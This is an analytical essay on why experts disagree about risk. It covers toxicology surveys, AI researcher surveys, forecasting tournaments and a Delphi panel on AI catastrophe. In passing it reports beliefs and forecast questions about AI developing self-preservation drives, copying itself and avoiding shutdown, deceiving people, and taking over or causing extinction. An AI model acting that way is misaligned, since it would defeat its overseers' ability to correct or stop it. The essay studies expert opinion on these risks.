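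Scientists who share a discipline also judge risk differently depending on their employer. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Those in industry thought chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) found a similar gap between industry and university toxicologists in a British survey with 312 responses. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) also found an employer effect among 150 Canadians, although only about 21 of them worked in private industry.

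In a shorter version of the American paper, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic report that industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than other toxicologists in animal tests as a guide to human health. But when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer in animals, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to people. This reversal is hard to explain by technical knowledge alone, since it occurred when the result was bad for chemical companies.

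Laboratories often give animals far larger doses than people ever receive, which is a technical reason to doubt such results. In the British survey, 86% of toxicologists agreed that effects seen only at high doses make cancer tests overstate the risk to humans. But university toxicologists know about this problem too, so it doesn't easily explain why those in industry had greater doubts.

In the Canadian survey, Slovic and colleagues gave everyone the same summary of animal experiments on an unnamed chemical and asked how strongly it indicated that the chemical causes cancer. The toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on society. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) studied biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico and found that women saw substantially more nuclear risk than men, and that differences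 in scientific training didn't account for the gap.

### Close to the technology, far from the danger

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued that the people who build a technology are often less sure about it than people one step away. Engineers who test a missile know which measurements were awkward and which assumptions nobody has checked, while the managers and officers who rely on it see a finished accuracy figure. Opponents of the programme are also uncertain, because they distrust the people who produced the figure. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because a plot of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle. The curve is a sketch based on historical research rather than a survey, so it has no sample size or measured effect.

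O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the University College London (UCL) survey of AI researchers, think it supports an idea similar to MacKenzie's, that "distance lends enchantment". The survey shows that researchers have varied hopes and fears, but to test MacKenzie's idea, it would have to ask people at different distances from the technology how certain they were, to see whether those in the middle were the most certain.

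Interviews about nanotechnology, published in 2007, seem to contradict MacKenzie. Of the 20 scientists interviewed at a major US research university, most of those who developed new materials saw no new or substantial risks, while most of those who studied effects on health and the environment worried about unforeseen risks. The developers also considered a narrower range of uncertainties, even though they were closest to the technology.

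The two accounts are compatible because people can know a technology well without knowing its risks equally well. A chemist who makes nanoparticles knows the chemistry directly but is less familiar with the evidence about what the particles do in a lung. Similarly, an engineer may know exactly how to train a language model without having examined whether it could help somebody make a weapon. The title "AI researcher" covers both people who build models and people who study their risks, so it is a poor guide to who knows most about a particular risk.

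### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what separates worried AI experts from calm ones. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes the first group as seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and the second as seeing it as an "uncontrollable agent".

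These are clusters of beliefs, and many people hold some from each. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying and still want aircraft engineers to worry about crashes.

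Here are some of the average scores by profession, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree":

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
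| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers' answers differed from those of the other respondents, but the group was very small. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. Their average scores are probably based on even fewer people, perhaps seven, because all nine are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). If one of those seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have moved by more than half a point.

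Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. People in industry were slightly more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time. The survey included fewer than twenty people from industry, so neither difference is strong evidence. Field collected these answers before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, so fewer people might now say that AGI is too far away to worry about.

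### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

Field asked people how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are. The people who knew these terms least were also the least worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

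The correlation between knowing the vocabulary of AI safety and worrying about AI can't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people learn the vocabulary. People who know what "herd immunity" means are probably more likely to trust vaccines, and learning about immunity may be one reason. Knowing what a "trine" is probably goes with believing in astrology too, but mostly because believers bother to learn the term.

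The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak. It was −0.23, which means that differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Another comparison shows a larger difference, but it relies on only about 26 people who knew scalable oversight well. Of these, 15%, or four people, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. None of the seven safety researchers agreed with the statement, so if all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the 15% to 21%.

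The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for the opposite argument.

Field also ran a small experiment, which can reveal more about causes. Survey software randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

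Field thinks this resistance to persuasion supports the idea that experts hold robust worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor proxy for years of training.

The much larger AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues seems to conflict with the claim that people who know little about AI safety don't worry. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the subject still gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.

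In both surveys, more exposure goes with more concern, but the surveys measure different things. Field asked whether catastrophic risks are "overstated", so people had to compare the danger with what others say about it. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and keeps hearing colleagues say 50% should agree that the risk is overstated. The least concerned people in Field's survey therefore may not have thought the risk negligible.

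The AI Impacts medians also count against the claim that researchers worry only because safety advocates persuaded them, since even those who had barely considered the question didn't answer close to zero. They count against the claim that researchers are calm only because they haven't thought about the risk, too, since those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of only 9%. The percentage format may have pushed up both groups' answers, though.

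### Employer, gender and region in the larger surveys

The employer effect that psychologists found among toxicologists is hard to see in the AI Impacts data. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. But groups with different views can have the same median when people answer in round numbers. If 20% of one group and 45% of another gave less than 5%, both medians could still be exactly 5%. People in industry were also less likely to take part, and the views of those who didn't are unknown.

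In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9%, compared with 7%). Financial self-interest alone doesn't explain the result for hype, since AI companies have the most to gain from inflated expectations.

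Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% and 4%), possibly because more of them have experienced it or know somebody who has. That would fit the finding that people judge causes of death partly by the cases they recall among people they know, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask about personal experience.

Researchers' fears about AI also vary with what they expect it to become. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the greatest worry for 2% and 10% respectively. Someone who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to fear it and more reason to object to hype. But expecting powerful AI doesn't reliably make people cautious, since those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed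 as quickly as possible.

Region made a clearer difference than employer in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. The researchers who studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years earlier than everyone else. All respondents had published in the same few conferences and journals, so a difference in discipline is unlikely to be the main cause. Expecting advanced AI sooner may make it seem more dangerous, but the survey can't show whether that happened here.

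### Four explanations

People in different jobs may judge risks differently because their training differed, because they chose those jobs for reasons connected with their views, because their income or career depends on a particular answer, or because their colleagues influence them. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey that questions everyone only once.

Self-selection is especially easy to overlook. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are very worried about AI, and 20% of them go into AI safety, compared with 1% of the others. The safety field then has 29 people, of whom 20, or 69%, are very worried, compared with 8% of the 971 who went elsewhere. A survey would find a large difference between the groups even though new knowledge, financial incentives and colleagues had changed nobody's views.

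Each explanation makes predictions that researchers could test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Views change during a course of study | Survey students before and after, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| Self-selection | Views differ before people start | Survey people before they choose a field, then follow them |
| Financial or career interest | Views change when people change employer, mainly on questions that affect the employer | Follow people who switch jobs, and include questions that don't affect either employer |
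| Influence of peers | Views converge within a team, even on questions that affect nobody's career | Follow newcomers whom an organisation assigns to teams at random |

Training doesn't explain well why toxicologists differ, since they share a discipline. Financial interest better explains their selective doubts about cancer findings, although self-selection could also contribute, since a toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are safe will be happier working for a company that makes them. There is much less evidence about AI researchers. AI Impacts has repeated its survey, but its published results compare groups of respondents and don't track how individuals changed their minds.

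A fellowship for safety researchers could test how it affects fellows' estimates of AI risk with two inexpensive surveys. It could ask all applicants for their estimates, ask again a year later, and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Both groups would have been worried enough to apply, so if only the fellows' estimates rose, the fellowship would be the likely cause. The test wouldn't separate the effect of the seminars from that of informal conversations during the fellowship.

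### The same questions for safety researchers

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together leaders in work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February, before the summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nobody answered below 5%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so the answers aren't estimates of AI risk alone.

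That median is five times the usual AI Impacts figure, but self-selection alone could produce such a gap. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose the other 59% gave an average of 3%. Then the average among those who gave at least 10% must have been

(14.4% − 0.59 × 3%) / 0.41 ≈ 31%

If AI Impacts had held a summit for only its more worried respondents, their mean would have been close to the safety leaders' 34%, without anyone changing their estimate. People with low estimates seldom become safety leaders, so the leaders' high estimates aren't independent confirmation that other researchers' estimates are too low. Safety leaders' colleagues and funding may also affect their estimates.

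The safety leaders surveyed leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the danger on which their field built its reputation, while 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. This is mild evidence against the crudest financial explanation, under which they would have asked for more money for the danger that made their field's name, though both kinds of work would keep money in the same community. Peer influence may also have played a part. Some attendees had argued for more work on human takeovers in memos that the organisers circulated, and some people read the memos before answering the survey.

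*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, as well as research. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the paper when they say that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones. The community's institutions do give peers a chance to influence each other, but judging its beliefs still requires examining its arguments. Medical schools also recruit people, teach them a shared vocabulary and help them into jobs, and we don't usually take that as evidence against medicine.

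Safety researchers may also hear few objections from people with different priorities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics (which includes work on bias and fairness) or a mixture, and then mapped co-authorship. They found that 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them.

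If authors with purely safety or purely ethics papers had chosen co-authors from among themselves at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one camp. The camps are therefore more separate than chance would make them, but they overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both sides. People also tend to write papers with others who study the same subject, so specialists in any two subjects might look just as separate. The map can't show whether working apart changed anyone's view of the risks, but it suggests that ethics researchers are about as likely as safety researchers to work mainly with people who share their concerns.

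### Warnings from people with something to lose

A group may lean one way because it knows more than everyone else, so a difference in opinion between fields doesn't show which field is right. But if you know which way a group leans, you can take that into account when weighing a member's opinion.

Suppose half of all new chemicals are dangerous. Industry toxicologists raise the alarm about 50% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. University toxicologists are quicker to worry, and raise it about 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. The chance that a chemical is dangerous then depends on who said what:

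| | Industry toxicologist | University toxicologist |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm | 91% | 80% |
| Says it is safe | 34% | 20% |

With these invented figures, alarm from industry is stronger evidence than alarm from a university, and the reverse is true of reassurance. Similarly, a company engineer who calls the company's own AI dangerous usually gives you more evidence than a campaigner who does, and a safety researcher who dismisses a popular fear usually gives you more than a company spokesperson who does.

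With AI, it is hard to tell which statements go against the speaker's interests. An engineer who resigns in protest may get a new career from the warning. If El Louadi is right that talk of catastrophe benefits the dominant AI firms, a warning from the head of one of them may do the speaker little harm, and deserves less extra weight than a similar warning from the head of a chemical company.

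## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

People who answer surveys about human extinction face no penalty for careless answers. Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to get more careful ones by paying for accuracy, asking forecasters to explain their numbers, and putting them in touch with people who disagree. If careless answers and closed professional circles cause much of the disagreement about AI risk, a good tournament should reduce that disagreement.

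Tournaments work well for elections and wars because those questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn how accurate they were. The company Good Judgment picks its superforecasters from the best performers in such tournaments, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years. But feedback doesn't remove every error. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

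In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction, partly because nobody gets feedback on such forecasts. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed to get around this problem.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked from June 2022 until forecasting closed on 31 October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate was meant to develop in stages. Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online teams, so that each side could work out its best arguments. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster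 team with an expert team, and the members debated and forecast again. A fourth stage of revisions followed.

The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They couldn't reward accuracy about 2100 until 2100, so for questions that resolve after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. For example, a participant might put a risk at 10%, and guess that the typical superforecaster will say 0.5% and the typical expert 4%. The participant's score depends on how close those two guesses are to what each group actually says. This rewards participants for understanding other people's views, but gives them no reason to correct their own forecasts.

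Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute. These are the median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

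The superforecaster medians come from 88 people, but the AI expert medians from only about 30. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. A future in which AI rules over billions of people would not count, so the experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the 5% that AI Impacts' respondents gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Under this strict definition, sceptical forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the great effort of killing them. Worried forecasters listed ways an AI might do it, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and added that it might need to succeed only once. The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the history of AI forecasting. Sceptics said that people have a poor record of predicting advanced AI, so predictions of its arrival deserve little trust, while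 worried forecasters said that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

The experts' extinction estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups had similar priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these threats. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded relative to the danger.

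### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never face an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

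That evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be harmless until it is much more capable, and then deadly, would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The most worried participants also expected other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were, which is harder to explain away. They seem not to have realised how unusual their own views were.

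Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then this person had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

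According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were the most committed to the subject, the final debates were between people who were especially hard to persuade.

The experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long taken existential risk seriously. As with the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, self-selection could account for much of the gap between the groups before they exchanged any arguments.

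Reciprocal scoring might have shown whose forecasts to trust, since some evidence suggests that people who do well on it also make better short-range forecasts. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. Both figures are well below the medians for their full groups. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length.

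### What the first scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
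| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI despite the prizes and debate, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. AI Impacts' respondents made the same error about mathematics.

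Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have much the same record, without any special insight into AI.

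Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

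The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule that nothing will change would also score perfectly on human extinction in every year before it happened, so it is a poor guide to catastrophe.

### Why being right about benchmarks isn't enough

The experts expected more AI progress than the superforecasters and were closer to the truth. They also gave a higher chance of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, from AI or anything else. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress therefore don't support the conclusion that they are probably right about extinction too.

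Progress on benchmarks also settles only part of the question. If only very capable AI could cause extinction, then

P(extinction) = P(capable AI) × P(extinction | capable AI)

Benchmark scores are evidence mostly about how likely capable AI is, and much less about whether such an AI would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, or whether governments would stop it in time.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The two groups still differed by a factor of six under the same assumption about AGI. A superforecaster who admitted being completely wrong about the speed of AI might move to about 1%, but would still have no reason to accept the experts' 6%.

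The scores don't support the sceptics either, because a superforecaster's good record on elections, or on these 38 questions, doesn't show that 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%. The lack of a correlation is itself weak evidence. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which gave researchers little chance of finding what correlates with accuracy. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

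*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. As with human forecasters, researchers still have to learn how far that success declines on other kinds of question. Alexander's first example is the conditional forecast, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. Most of the argument about AI risk consists of conditional forecasts.

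### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg (2025) later published the study as a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

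The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, which the earlier tournament had lacked. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

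Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would resolve by 2030.

A good crux for this purpose is one where the two sides expect different answers. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. By 2030, testers will report whether AI has developed certain dangerous abilities. The worried person gives this an 80% chance, and would move to 23% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't. The sceptic gives it a 20% chance, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. These numbers are consistent, since each person's possible future estimates, weighted by probability, average out to their present one. The two will end up 20 points apart if AI develops the abilities and 7.5 points apart if it doesn't. Someone who trusts both equally,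 and so gives the abilities a 50% chance, should expect the gap to shrink from 19 points to about 14.

If the two people agreed on how likely the abilities were, they couldn't expect the test to bring their estimates closer on average, because each person's expected estimate after the test would equal their current one.

The best crux that both groups shared was much weaker than this invented one. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress on many ordinary AI abilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

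The result suggests that most of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030, though there may be better questions that nobody thought of, and the institute invited readers to look for them. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

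The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. These outcomes are broader than the "existential catastrophe" in the main question, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the wider definition and some from the longer period, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

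The remaining disagreement was largely about starting points. The sceptics took an outside view in which the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated before they changed their estimates much. The worried group started from the example of large animals that died out when more intelligent humans arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. No experiment in the project could show which starting point was better.

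Scientists in other fields also seldom give up a theory after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects described a change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said the joint studies had shown when each side's ideas held. The AI forecasters had no such new data to share.

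Several sceptics were uncomfortable with the label. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The group's median of 0.12% is above the 0.1% at which the precaution in the earlier C/L example was worth buying. Both groups could therefore support a cheap enough precaution without either changing its estimate.

### Twenty-four risks, none below 5%

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration were both designed to make people argue. In a Delphi study, by contrast, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. A famous professor has less influence than in a meeting because nobody knows who wrote what, and people who misread a question can correct themselves when they answer again.

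Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 272 experts through three such rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Assuming practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

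These numbers differ sharply from the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies defined "catastrophe" differently. In the tournament it meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity, while in the Delphi study it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

The money threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, whereas US regulators usually value a life saved at more than $10 million. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would also pass the threshold, although AI would account for only part of the losses. An expert who added up losses over the period could therefore give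 fraud a high chance of "catastrophe" without expecting anything that most people would call one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have been thinking of different kinds of harm.

The answers also look too high when put together. Suppose 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each had 5%, and all were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

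1 − (0.9^18 × 0.95^6) ≈ 89%

The risks overlap, so the experts need not have believed this. Cyberattacks, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It seems unlikely that most of the experts would have given a figure close to 89% if asked once about all AI catastrophes together. *Support Theory* would predict such an inflated total.

The answer format may also partly explain why no risk fell below 5%. A person with no idea how to divide 100% among five levels might put 20% in each. The study reports averages, so if a quarter of the experts did that and the rest gave catastrophe no chance, the result would still be 5%. The risk to the welfare of AI systems may be an example. It came out above 5% even though the scale didn't list AI systems among the things that could suffer harm and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

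The experts chose to take part, and people willing to spend three rounds rating AI risks are likely to think those risks are important. Many of the experts are also co-authors of the paper. Panelists can correct misunderstandings by reading each other's reasons, but this won't remove a leaning that most of them share.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. They add that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because anything that raised all the answers equally would leave the order unchanged. But the order depends on the question, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by expected severity. The AI researchers surveyed likewise didn't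 always worry most about the risks they expected to do the most damage.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers need repeated surveys to see whether experts learn from events. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

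For one early result, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each of its descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress best matched reality. It first reported that experts gave the rapid version a 23% chance. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote in a two-person race should put the candidate's chance of winning at 0%. The institute accepted the point and changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description.

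Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to a later summary in which the institute described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both disputes are a reason to read the exact question before quoting a panel's percentage.

Events seem to have changed forecasters' views more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. By then, the superforecasters'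 median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The panel can't show which events changed people's minds, and about three-quarters of participants changed their ratings by no more than one point.

Their forecasts still lagged behind the technology. The institute asked for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In mathematics, the panel's experts had given a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year later.

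The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates of catastrophe, collected in May and June 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, catastrophe meant that over 10% of people die within five years. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause one:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
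| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

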